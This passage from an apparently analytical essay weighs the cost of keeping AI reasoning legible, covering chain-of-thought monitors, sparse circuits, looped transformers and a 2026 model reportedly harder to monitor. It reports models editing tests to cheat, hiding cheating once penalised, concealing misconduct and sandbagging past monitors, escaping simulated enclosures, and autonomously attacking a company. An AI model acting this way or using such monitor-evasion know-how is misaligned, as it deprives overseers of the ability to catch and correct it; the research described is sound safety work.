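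## What legible reasoning and legible models cost, as measured

Google's C++ teams and the Linux distributions mostly accepted slowdowns of up to about 2 per cent to catch errors or inspect their programs. In AI, the measured performance penalty for legibility ranges from almost nothing to a thousandfold increase in compute, depending on which part of the model the developer wants to make readable. Developers adopted written reasoning to make models more capable, and legibility was a by-product.

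### Written reasoning as a gain in ability

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google found that a language model solved many more problems if its prompt included examples with the working written out. PaLM's score on a set of school maths problems rose from 18 to 57 per cent. In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1. Both groups wanted better answers and got a readable record as well, much as FORTRAN saved labour and also gave programmers readable source.

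Ability and monitorability can also rise together after training. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that in almost all of 24 simulated environments, a monitor that read the chain of thought did substantially better than one that saw only actions and answers. Models also became easier to monitor as they thought for longer, and developers would usually pay for longer thinking on a hard problem anyway.

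Customers can also benefit from legible reasoning. Early in 2025, a programmer found that OpenAI's o3-mini could do almost all of a task but kept failing at one part that looked easy. The programmer tried Claude 3.7 Sonnet, read its reasoning, and saw that it managed that part only when it had room to write out every step. The programmer then compared token counts and concluded that o3-mini, whose reasoning was hidden, had probably been writing too little. The programmer switched to Claude for the task because it was easier to correct, not because it seemed smarter.

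That sale came from legibility, so it counts toward the private benefit *p*. But it is one anecdote, and nobody knows how many customers choose a model this way. The programmer also expected the advantage to fade once models stopped benefiting from human advice about how to think. But by then legible reasoning might be standard practice, and developers might keep it for a while out of habit.

Developers have reasons not to show customers a model's full reasoning. Baker and colleagues point out that a model may write down dangerous information before it decides to refuse a request, and that a rival can more easily train its own model on full reasoning than on a summary. Training the reasoning to be presentable may teach the model to hide its intentions, so they suggest showing customers a summary written by another model. The monitor can then still read the original reasoning, but customers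 have less to debug with.

The developer still has the full text for its own debugging. OpenAI's monitor found the two cheats that worked on almost every training problem, as well as cheats that worked on only one. In one case, the model recovered the reference solution from compiled files that someone had forgotten to delete.

### Small costs

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. An earlier version had mixed languages in its chain of thought, so DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language. It reported that this made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced the model's performance. The reward is only for consistent language, not for revealing more about what the model is doing.

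Researchers have also simplified attention, the part of a transformer that carries information from one token to another, with little loss of performance. Normally each token can draw on all the earlier ones. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) trained finished models further with a penalty on every link between tokens, adjusted automatically to keep prediction error close to a set target. GPT-2 kept 0.22 per cent of its links, or fewer than one per token on average, and the larger OLMo-7B kept 0.44 per cent.

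The targets let OLMo's error rise slightly, from 2.25 to 2.29, so it typically gave the correct next token about 4 per cent less probability. It largely kept its scores on standard benchmarks. In return, the parts of a model responsible for a simple task had up to 100 times fewer links between them. This is a little like having frame pointers, since a researcher can follow which token passed information to which. But the layers between the attention steps, which hold most of a transformer's weights, are no easier to read. The experiments also used short texts, of 64 tokens for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo.

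Another option that takes little extra compute is to question the model afterwards. OpenAI found that follow-up questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" made models easier to monitor, mainly because of the models' reasoning about the question rather than their answers. The developer needs to ask only when a response calls for a closer look. If a model normally writes 5,000 tokens and the developer adds a 1,000-token follow-up to one response in 100, the model writes 0.2 per cent more text. OpenAI had tried only a few kinds of question and called the results preliminary.

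### Monitorability depends on the training data

If monitorability improved whenever ability did, competition would produce it without anyone having to give anything up. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, tested whether it does on two small models, with about 1.5 and 4 billion parameters. They trained copies of each on maths, code, science or instruction-following problems, or on mixtures of them, and rewarded the copies only for correct answers and the right format.

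In most of their tests, a monitor read the chain of thought and judged whether a hint planted in the question had influenced the answer. The monitor's score is the share of influenced answers it catches multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers it clears. A monitor that catches 80 per cent and clears 90 per cent scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores 0.

The training data made a large difference. The larger model's score peaked at 0.63 when the mixture included instruction-following problems, such as writing an answer that meets several stated constraints, and at 0.54 when it didn't. Adding a separate stage of instruction-following training after the mixture that lacked these problems raised the larger model's peak from 0.54 to 0.64 and the smaller model's from 0.42 to 0.57. That stage was as long as the first, so it doubled the number of training steps.

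A model's ability did not reliably predict how easy its reasoning was to monitor. Across the saved versions of each model, ability and monitorability rose together on some kinds of task, but on others one fell as the other rose. Training the smaller model only on instruction-following problems made its reasoning easier to monitor but made it much worse at other tasks. In another test, doubling the maximum length of its responses during maths training improved its ability slightly but lowered its average monitorability score from 0.36 to 0.29.

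That last result seems to contradict OpenAI's finding that longer thinking helps a monitor. But OpenAI asked finished models to think for longer, while Xiong and colleagues changed how much room the model had during training, so both results could be right. Xiong and colleagues also found that models with higher scores paid more attention to the question and, when answering, often paid less attention to their reasoning. Since the hints were in the question, some of the improvement may come from the way the test works. Results from a 4-billion-parameter model also may not hold for a much larger one.

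### Shorter reasoning and a partial repair

Every token costs money, so competing developers will want shorter chains of thought. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues shortened the reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, by rewarding it for correct answers that took fewer tokens. An AI judge scored each chain from 0 to 4 on whether it contained all the reasoning behind the answer and whether a person could follow it. On a test of difficult science questions, the combined score fell from 3.79 to 3.48.

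The team then trained the shortened model to put more information about its answer into its reasoning. For each question the model wrote several chains of thought, each followed by an answer. The reward for a chain, leaving out an adjustment for the answer's length, was

```
log( P(answer | its own chain) / average of P(answer | each chain) )
```

Suppose there are four chains, and an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and almost zero after the other three. The average is 0.2, so the reward is log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. If the answer has a probability of 0.8 after all four chains, the reward is zero, because its own chain gives no extra information about it. A model could earn this reward by inventing a private code, so the team also penalised changes in the answers that followed a given chain.

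| Test | Share of the lost score recovered | Share of the token savings kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond, science | 56% | 80% |
| MMLU-Pro, many subjects | 42% | 82% |
| AIME, competition maths | 24% | 73% |

Suppose the first training cut a typical chain from 1,000 tokens to 600. Keeping 80 per cent of the savings, as in the top row, would give a chain of 680 tokens. The developer would pay for about 13 per cent more tokens than with the shortest version, but still about a third fewer than at the start, and would recover just over half of the loss. The model did no worse on the other two tests after the repair.

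A 13 per cent increase is well above what most C++ and Linux developers accepted, although AI prices have been falling so fast that customers might barely notice it. The repair also worked least well on competition maths, where a model has the most reasoning to write down. A developer that wants the cheapest possible model has no reason to make the repair unless it values the monitor.

### Giving up the gain from penalising bad thoughts

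When Baker and colleagues penalised a model for suspicious reasoning, it improved at first but later learned to hide its cheating. Giving up that early improvement is part of the monitorability tax. The obvious way to avoid this loss would be to apply the penalty but stop before the model starts hiding anything.

The team could see when that happened only because it had designed the tasks to catch cheating. The model was able to edit the tests, though it had been told not to. The researchers counted a solution as a cheat if it passed the edited tests but failed the original ones. In ordinary training, a developer has no such check on most kinds of misbehaviour. If the monitor raised fewer alarms and results improved, the developer could not tell whether the model had improved or had learned to hide its cheating. Baker and colleagues therefore thought it might be safer to leave the chain of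 thought alone and give up the gain.

A developer can instead use the monitor after training, to discard flagged answers and ask the model for new ones. If the monitor rejects 5 per cent of answers, the model needs about 1.05 attempts on average, which takes about 5 per cent more compute. If it rejects half, the compute doubles. In the experiment, by the middle of training, the unpenalised model cheated so much that it often failed to produce an acceptable answer in 32 attempts.

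This comparison also showed that the safe period was short. Early on, the penalised model was better even after the researchers filtered both models' answers. About a quarter of the way through training, its accepted answers began to include many more cheats, while the other model's cheating rate stayed low.

A milder form of the same pressure is harder to avoid. OpenAI used its monitor to find and repair faulty training problems, which is one of the main private benefits of legible reasoning. But the researchers could repair only the faults that the monitor found, so over time training might favour cheats that the model doesn't mention in its reasoning. Baker and colleagues had seen no evidence of this, and called the effect very slight if it exists.

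Anwar, Bakker and colleagues tried to undo the damage. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model against a monitor until the monitor caught only 1.4 per cent of its cheats, then applied their repair. The monitor then caught 37 per cent, while false alarms rose only from 2.9 to 3.9 per cent. Longer text explained little of the improvement, because the monitor caught only 3.9 per cent of cheats by a model trained just to write chains of the same length. The monitor in OpenAI's experiment caught nearly all the cheats of the model that had never faced a penalty, so a developer does much better to avoid training against the monitor than to repair the model afterwards.

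### Answers that a weaker checker can follow

An earlier experiment at OpenAI traded accuracy for answers that people could check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to solve school maths problems in a way that a smaller model could verify. In some rounds they rewarded the larger model for correct solutions that the smaller one accepted, and in others for wrong solutions that it wrongly accepted. They kept retraining the smaller model to tell correct solutions from wrong ones.

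The helpful version of the model became more accurate during training, and people with limited time became better at judging its solutions. But a model trained only to reach the right answer was more accurate still, and people found its solutions harder to check. The training also made deliberately wrong solutions more convincing to people, so the method depends on the developer deploying the helpful version.

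The performance loss arose partly because the solution that people read was also the model's working. A reasoning model can work a problem out in any form and then write a clean solution, which may require little more than the extra tokens. The result is therefore a better guide to models of 2024 than to current ones. A clean solution would make the answer checkable, but it wouldn't make the chain of thought any easier to monitor.

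### A smaller model that thinks for longer

A large model does more computation for each token than a small one, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. For its 2025 tests, OpenAI trained models whose pretraining compute (used in the first and largest stage of training) varied by a factor of about 100. It gave them the same further training in maths, science and coding, and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. It then compared how easy the models were to monitor at the same level of ability.

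A developer planning to run a large model at low effort could usually run a smaller one at higher effort instead. The smaller model could perform about as well and was easier to monitor, but it used more compute. In a hypothetical example, the large model has four times as many parameters as the small one and writes 1,000 tokens, while the small one needs 8,000 tokens to reach the same score. Compute per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so the small model uses about a quarter as much compute per token. Because it writes eight times as many tokens, it uses about twice as much compute in total, which is a tax of about 100 per cent.

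The developer could also have used that extra compute on the large model. If the large model wrote 2,000 tokens, its score might rise from 70 to 73, so choosing the small model would mean scoring three points lower at equal compute. OpenAI describes the lost ability as small compared with the gain in monitorability.

OpenAI did not count delay. If the small model in the example produces tokens three times as fast, its 8,000 tokens still take 2.7 times as long as the large model's 1,000. A customer waiting for an answer might object to the delay more than to the price. But a smaller model is cheaper to train, which would offset some of the cost for a developer that doesn't also need the large one.

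The exchange works only when the large model is running below full effort. At full effort, the large model may reach scores that no smaller model can match, however long it reasons, so more compute would not recover the lost ability. Companies compete hardest over those scores. They have more room to make the exchange in routine work, for which many customers already choose smaller models.

The evidence comes from one training run per model size, and the medium-sized model's monitorability departed noticeably from the trend. OpenAI measured ability on the same kinds of problem it had used in training, so the small models might fall further behind on unfamiliar work. It found little change in monitorability over two of its largest reinforcement learning runs at the time, but its newer models are harder to monitor.

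### Models with readable circuits

Trying to make the computation itself readable carries by far the largest measured performance penalty. In an ordinary model, each neuron, a small unit that combines incoming numbers, connects to thousands of others, and most neurons seem to do several unrelated jobs. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes an attempt to train models in which each neuron has only a few dozen connections.

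A weight is the number that sets the strength of one connection. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code and, after every step, set all but the largest weights to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. They gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while it still performed well, and called the remainder a circuit.

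At the same level of prediction error, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary dense models. The circuit for quotation marks had 12 parts and nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another identifies its type, and an attention step copies the type to the end of the text. A researcher needed about a day to work out each of the three circuits the team studied closely.

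Reading a circuit also let the team predict a fault. One model determined how many brackets to close at the end of a list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. The researchers reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average, and the model did make mistakes on long lists. Dense models of similar ability did too, so in this case a readable model helped people find a fault in models they could not read.

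Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. DeepSeek-V3's training cost about $5.6 million. If the same multiples applied at that scale, training a sparse equivalent would cost between $560 million and $5.6 billion. Corbató had warned that a much smaller factor, 5 or 10 in the wrong places, could make an operating system fail.

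Part of the inefficiency comes from the hardware. GPUs are fast because they multiply full blocks of numbers, and they save little time when zeros are scattered irregularly through a block. The training method was also wasteful because it left many neurons that did nothing. Gao and colleagues saw considerable room for improvement, but did not expect sparse models of this kind to ever approach the efficiency of dense ones or reach the abilities of the leading models.

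Making sparse models larger improved both their ability and their readability, but the team struggled to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Later research has done more to show the benefits of sparsity than to reduce its cost. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be interpreted one at a time, which is not true of dense models. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still lists the size limit and the much higher training cost as problems.

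However much a company valued readable circuits, it could not sell an assistant at 100 times the price of equally capable rivals. A sparse model might still be affordable as a tool for inspecting a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal numbers. When they changed the sparse model's representation of a double quotation mark to that of a single one and used the bridges to make the corresponding change in the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A similar change in another task had a weaker effect.

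With such a bridge, the developer would pay the high cost only to build and use the sparse model, while customers' requests would run on the dense model at the normal price. The team suggests saving more by training the sparse model only on a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception. So far they have tried bridges only on small models and simple tasks.

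## GPT-6 Astra and reasoning that is not written down

Most of those performance losses were measured in laboratory experiments. In September 2026, unwritten reasoning became an issue for a leading commercial model. About two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the technology news site The Information reported that part of the model used recurrent depth. A model with recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer, passes its internal numbers through the same layers several times before it writes each token, so it can do more of its reasoning without putting it into words.

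In July several OpenAI models had autonomously attacked the company Hugging Face. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, said that reading the models' chains of thought had been one of the only ways for investigators to piece together what happened (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model*). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if The Information was right, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry".

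OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied within hours. He wrote that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting", and that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. According to Kahn, Pachocki and several colleagues said they had limited the use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had co-written the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes.

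Pachocki's statement about depth did not mention loops. Sebastian Raschka, who writes books on building language models, noted that a model with twice as many ordinary layers would fit the statement equally well. He still thought it highly likely that Astra used some form of looping.

### How a looped transformer works

A transformer passes a list of numbers for each token through a series of layers, and each layer normally has its own weights. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small Chinese model from July 2026 whose weights anyone can download, has 22 layers. It runs the list through all 22, then runs the result through the same 22 again before choosing the next token.

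```
ordinary, 44 blocks:   token -> 1 -> 2 -> ... -> 44 -> next token

looped, 22 blocks:     token -> 1 -> 2 -> ... -> 22
                             -> 1 -> 2 -> ... -> 22 -> next token
```

The looped model needs less memory because both passes use the same weights. By Raschka's figures, about a quarter of Nanbeige's 3 billion parameters are in the tables that convert between tokens and numbers, which leaves about 2.25 billion in the blocks. A version with 44 separate blocks would have about 4.5 billion parameters in the blocks and 5.25 billion in total, so looping makes the model about 43 per cent smaller.

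However, it saves no arithmetic, because the processor still has to run 44 blocks for every token. It also doesn't shrink the KV cache, the stored results that let a transformer avoid processing earlier tokens again. Each pass produces different results, and the model needs both sets. Nanbeige's developers tried sharing one set between the two passes, which halved the cache but made the model worse.

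Looping can move reasoning out of the text. Suppose a problem takes 88 steps, each needing the result of the one before, and each block can carry out one step. A model that runs through 22 blocks once per token has to write down three intermediate results before it can write the answer. If it runs through them twice, it needs to write down only one. With four passes it can write the answer directly, and a monitor has no intermediate results to read. Real models don't divide problems so neatly, but research that Raschka describes suggests that looping helps most with this kind of problem. In experiments that kept the number of parameters fixed, extra loops barely changed the amount of stored information but improved performance on multi-step maths problems.

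A looped model can still write out its reasoning, as Raschka explains. Looping adds computation before the next token, as extra ordinary blocks would. Astra still writes a chain of thought and OpenAI's monitors still read it, although Kahn's article describes the final answer as a looped model's only natural-language output.

### The reported savings of 50 to 90 per cent

Kahn also wrote that studies had found looped transformers could match standard ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power. Kahn named none of these studies, and the research that Raschka reviews shows much smaller savings.

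The reported range does fit the savings in memory. A model that runs the same blocks twice stores half as many block weights as an ordinary model of the same depth. With four passes it stores a quarter as many, and with ten passes a tenth, a saving of 90 per cent. The range may therefore have originally referred to parameters, although that is only a guess.

The best evidence on computation comes from SMELT, a September 2026 paper that looped the middle half of a model's blocks twice. To compare this design fairly with an ordinary model, SMELT narrowed the lists of numbers so that each token took about as much computation, added weights elsewhere to restore the total number of weights, and kept the KV caches comparable. It estimated, from curves fitted to models of up to 54 billion parameters, that the looped design needed 6.8 to 18 per cent less training compute to reach the same prediction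 error.

On a training run that would otherwise cost $1 billion, that saves $68 million to $180 million. A developer that refused to use loops would need 7 to 22 per cent more training compute than a rival that used them. That is far more than the roughly 2 per cent that most C++ and Linux developers accepted, but far less than Kahn's figures would imply.

The saving may not hold for the largest models. Mixture-of-Recursions, a 2025 design that gives some tokens more passes than others, did worse than an ordinary transformer at the smallest size tested, about 135 million parameters. At larger sizes it often did better, especially when training used little computation. When training used the most computation, several of the designs performed almost equally well. Nanbeige's developers found that a third pass brought too little improvement to justify the extra computation.

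### How much a model can compute between words

Opaque serial depth measures the longest chain of computation a model can carry out without writing any of it down. It counts only steps that depend on earlier ones, so a thousand multiplications done in parallel add no more depth than one.

A transformer with 50 blocks that writes 1,000 tokens can carry out a chain of up to 50,000 block steps, but the chain has to pass through a written token at least once every 50 steps. If the model loops its blocks twice, that limit rises to 100 steps. Looping a few times is a modest change compared with a model that passed its internal numbers directly from each token to the next, which could run all 50,000 steps without relying on the text.

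Some published models loop more than Nanbeige's. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, has released Ouro-Thinking, which runs 48 blocks four times. A 3.5-billion-parameter research model from 2025 has two opening blocks, four blocks that it can repeat as many times as the user chooses, and two closing blocks.

| Model | Separate blocks | Passes through the looped blocks | Block steps per token |
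|---|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 22 | 2 | 44 |
| Ouro-Thinking 2.6B | 48 | 4 | 192 |
| Research model, 3.5 billion parameters | 8 | 8 | 36 |
| The same research model | 8 | 64 | 260 |

These counts are only a rough guide, because each block contains several operations in sequence and some designs put more into a block than others.

OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders can't turn Pachocki's "factor of two" into a number. If GPT-4 had 100 blocks, Astra could have up to 200 block steps per token, for example by running 50 blocks four times. Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, once proposed that a model no longer relies mainly on text when it can carry out 100,000 operations in sequence without using text. He estimated that GPT-3 carries out about 400 per token, so a model with twice GPT-4's depth would still be far below his threshold. Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security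 Institute criticised the threshold as a poor test, and a model might be able to plan something harmful in far fewer steps.

A looped model's depth is also easier to change than that of an ordinary transformer, which is fixed by its weights. The 3.5-billion-parameter model was trained with a randomly varying number of loops, so whoever runs it can choose 8, 32 or 64. It improved little after about eight loops on a test of common sense, but kept improving on maths and coding. If OpenAI trained Astra this way, it could deepen the model by changing a setting, but outsiders do not know whether it did.

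The limit also depends on how the model stores its results for earlier tokens. If the first pass on a new token can read stored results from the last pass on earlier tokens, a hidden chain of computation can continue from one token to the next and grow deeper as the text gets longer. A developer might share stored results between passes just to save memory, so an auditor would need to know whether passes share them, as well as the number of loops.

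### What OpenAI found in Astra

OpenAI released Astra and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September. The card reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI tried three kinds of monitor. One read only the chain of thought, another read only the model's actions and answers, and a third read everything.

On average, the monitor given only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol. The monitor given everything also did worse at most output lengths, while the monitor given only actions did better. Most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter chains of thought, and sometimes none. When OpenAI compared chains of thought of similar length, much of the gap disappeared for the longer ones.

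Astra remained harder to monitor in some tests, including one of destructive actions. In a set of health questions, a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave reasons that looked independent of that opinion, so even a long chain did little to help a monitor detect the influence.

OpenAI also measured how well models could control their chains of thought, for example by writing only in lower-case letters when told to. A model that can do this might also be able to leave out something incriminating. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed such instructions 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for Sol and 1.7 per cent for the older GPT-5.5. In March 2026, OpenAI still described models' reasoning as generally interpretable and easy to monitor.

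Astra escaped detection more often than Sol when OpenAI told it to conceal misconduct. It could also deliberately do badly on a test without the monitors reliably detecting it. Monitors with access to actions as well as reasoning were much better at catching sabotage, though they still missed some.

One result suggests that a model still has difficulty hiding a task that requires a lot of written reasoning. OpenAI asked Astra to secretly solve maths problems that normally took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens while it did other work. The monitor with access to everything detected the hidden problem every time. The greater risk is therefore from misconduct that requires little or no written reasoning.

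More tasks now fall into that group. Before Astra's release, the UK AI Security Institute tested it on competition maths without letting it write any reasoning. The hardest problems Astra could solve half the time would take a person an estimated 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. The institute had little time for testing and warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. It could generally understand Astra's written reasoning, but found it more compressed than Sol's, with more unclear phrases.

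OpenAI considered Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That probably reflects some real improvement, since Astra also did better in tests of its actions. But when a model becomes harder to monitor, fewer flags are weaker evidence that it misbehaves less.

OpenAI responded partly by extending its monitoring to all outside use in which Astra operates tools. The system card says this comes at "significant compute cost", but OpenAI gave no figure. OpenAI also promises in the system card not to accept further losses of monitoring "beyond a limit". As Gizmodo noted, it doesn't explain how it might define that limit.

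### Loops or better pretraining

Tomek Korbak, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, said that Astra was harder to monitor because it was more intelligent, not because its architecture had changed. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay published three days after the release, Pachocki (2026) wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring was "progressively diminishing", and gave three causes.

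The first cause is that models now mix their reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AI systems. OpenAI has to supervise many of those interactions, but it had tried to keep pressure from that supervision off the reasoning itself. This was its main reason for hiding the chain of thought from customers when it released its first reasoning model, and stopping rivals from copying it was secondary. The second cause is that models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning. The third is that better pretraining has made them much more capable even when they write no reasoning.

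OpenAI's study of 10 November examined these causes more systematically, covering pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and training data written by other models. It measured monitorability indirectly, by how much a model can do without a chain of thought and how well it can control its chain of thought. OpenAI called both measures imperfect. Better pretraining and some architectural changes increased what a model could do without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning and model-written data could increase its control.

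They judged the quality of pretraining by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means that the model is on average as unsure of the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones. The main purpose of pretraining is to lower perplexity. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collected further evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without written reasoning, and called on all the leading developers to publish this relationship for their own models.

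The November study supports Pachocki's claim that monitorability would have declined without loops. But loops may still have made a difference to Astra, because some architectural changes had the same kind of effect as better pretraining. The cleanest test would compare Astra with a model trained the same way but without loops, and only OpenAI could run it.

Other developers' models are moving in the same direction. In May, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, drew on 25 interviews with experts and concluded that the foundations of AI oversight would probably erode without intervention. In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported from its pre-release tests that leading models increasingly solved hard problems without visible reasoning, and had better control over what their reasoning showed. When the institute told them to break out of weak simulated enclosures,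 recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. By contrast, OpenAI's action-only monitor had done better on Astra than on Sol. Given these mixed results, watching actions may not reliably make up for the loss of written reasoning, and the institute said that no other method could yet fully replace it. Taylor and colleagues add that recent incidents, including one during the institute's own testing, show that AI systems do not always behave as their developers intend.

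If better pretraining is the main cause, legibility could require a much larger sacrifice than the 7 to 22 per cent extra training compute needed to do without loops. A developer can avoid loops and still build a better model next year, but holding back pretraining to preserve monitorability would mean giving up much of the improvement that customers pay for.

Extra training might be a less burdensome remedy. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, the training stage that partly restored shortened reasoning also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models with undamaged reasoning. But nobody has yet shown that this method would get a model as capable as Astra to write out steps it no longer needs to write.

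### Whether rivals would go further

Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, welcomed Pachocki's reply but warned that "even if OpenAI doesn't go further, others might". He urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worried about OpenAI itself, writing that if it developed the technique further, it could add far more loops and destroy chain-of-thought monitoring altogether. Both were more concerned about the precedent than about Astra's own loops. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, similarly wasn't too worried about a model twice as deep as GPT-4, but thought a slide towards many loops would be very dangerous.

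Raschka thought the alarm was excessive. OpenAI had always hidden most of its models' reasoning from users, so little would change for them. He also pointed out that stronger models generally need fewer tokens. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model than Sol, writes about 80 per cent more tokens to get similar results, yet he doubted that anyone was very concerned about Sol being less interpretable. A shorter chain of thought might just mean that the model makes fewer mistakes and so has fewer to correct.

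He is probably right that two or three loops are no worse than the same number of extra ordinary blocks. But his comparison of Luna and Sol doesn't show that shorter reasoning is harmless. In OpenAI's 2025 tests, smaller models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor than larger models of equal ability. The move to larger models may therefore have made monitoring harder too, even if few people objected.

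Joshua Achiam of OpenAI raised a different objection, that chain-of-thought monitoring was always going to be too fragile for long-term safety and that organising the industry around it was a mistake. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that a method's eventual failure is no reason to break it while it is still useful and nothing can replace it.

### Arguments for and against a wider shift

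The main technical argument for unwritten reasoning is that writing discards information. If a model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000, the choice can convey at most about 17 bits. The internal state behind that choice might consist of 10,000 numbers of 16 bits each, or 160,000 bits in total. A model that could pass those numbers on directly would not have to reduce its intermediate results to words.

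The difference in practice is smaller than those figures suggest. Much of the internal information is redundant, and a transformer can already use what it computed for earlier tokens. But it can't feed the results of its late layers back into its early ones, except through the text. In August 2026, researchers tested a way round this called a full-bandwidth transformer, which combines each new token with the final internal state from the previous token. A model of this kind with about 1 billion parameters wrote shorter reasoning on a set of maths problems and was at least as accurate. The reasoning was no longer shorter after the researchers trained the model to follow instructions, which nearly every commercial model has to do.

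That kind of design is slower to train. When an ordinary transformer trains on a text of 10,000 tokens, it can process them all at once, because the whole text is available from the start. If each token's computation needs the final internal state from the token before, the computer has to process the tokens one at a time, which leaves much of a GPU's power unused. Engineers can reduce the problem with approximations, but these lose some of the design's benefit.

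Loops within a single token mostly avoid this problem, because the computer can make the first pass over all 10,000 tokens together, then the second, and so on. This helps explain why developers have adopted loops before the more opaque designs. More passes still make training slower, and Nanbeige's developers found that they also made it less stable.

Developers also have a huge supply of human writing, including proofs, worked solutions and arguments, that a model can learn from if it reasons in words. No comparable record exists of reasoning in internal numbers, so a model has to learn to use them without examples. But a looped model doesn't need examples of written reasoning to benefit from extra computation, because it can learn to use its loops while it learns to predict ordinary text.

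Developers also have commercial reasons both to give up legible reasoning and to keep it. A model that writes less costs less to run, and Kahn reports that many business customers are complaining about their AI bills. Rivals also find it harder to copy a model's reasoning if less of it is in the text. But a developer needs to find faults in its own models, and the Hugging Face attack showed how much it may depend on written reasoning after something goes wrong. Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to become a growing constraint on AI progress. If he is right, a developer that gave up legible reasoning might have to delay its next model or restrict its use, losing some of the saving.

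These incentives differ between developers. OpenAI runs Astra on its own computers, so it can monitor it and suffers some of the consequences when the model misbehaves. Nanbeige and ByteDance have published the weights of their looped models, and people who download them can run them without a monitor. Those users also benefit most from models that need less memory, because many have only one or two GPUs. Developers of open-weight models therefore have more to gain from loops than OpenAI does, and less to gain from reasoning they can monitor. The Nanbeige and ByteDance models are small, with about 3 billion parameters each, so their unwritten reasoning matters less for now. Anthropic and Google do not publish the designs of their leading models, so outsiders can't tell whether those use loops.

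## Requiring every competitor to pay: Ada and the proposals for AI

A developer that gives up performance to keep its model's reasoning legible has less to fear from its rivals if they all have to do the same. From the 1980s until 1997, the US Department of Defense imposed this kind of requirement on its software suppliers by telling them to write in Ada, a programming language it had commissioned to make military software easier to read, maintain and trust.

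### One language for the whole department

Between 1968 and 1973 the US Department of Defense's spending on computer systems rose by 51 per cent, although hardware was getting much cheaper. The National Research Council's *Ada and Beyond* (1997), a review the department requested, cites an estimate that the department's systems used at least 450 languages and dialects. Many systems were written in assembler for processors that nobody else used. Often only the company that had written a system could maintain it.

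A contractor in that position had little reason to write readable code, since obscure code protected its maintenance business. The contractor would also bear much of the cost of legibility, though the department would get most of the benefit.

A team led by Jean Ichbiah at CII-Honeywell Bull won a competition to design the new language in 1979. This fragment shows one way in which Ada was meant to make programs both clearer and safer:

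```
type Feet   is range 0 .. 60_000;
type Metres is range 0 .. 20_000;

Altitude  : Feet;
Clearance : Metres;
```

If a programmer later writes `Altitude + Clearance`, the compiler rejects the program because feet and metres are different types. That check adds no running time. If a calculation gives `Altitude` a value of 70,000, the program reports an error while it runs. This second check does add running time, as would the bounds checks that C left out.

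In June 1983 the Defense Department ordered its suppliers to use Ada for new mission-critical software, such as weapons and command systems. In 1987 it extended the rule to almost all its software, unless another approved language would cost less over the program's life. According to GAO's *Defense Policies and Plans for Implementing Ada* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, congressional committees believed the department was losing the savings expected from Ada because too many systems still used other languages. Congress therefore used an appropriations act to require Ada from June 1991 "where cost effective", unless an official granted an exemption.

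### A contractor that wanted to stay with assembler

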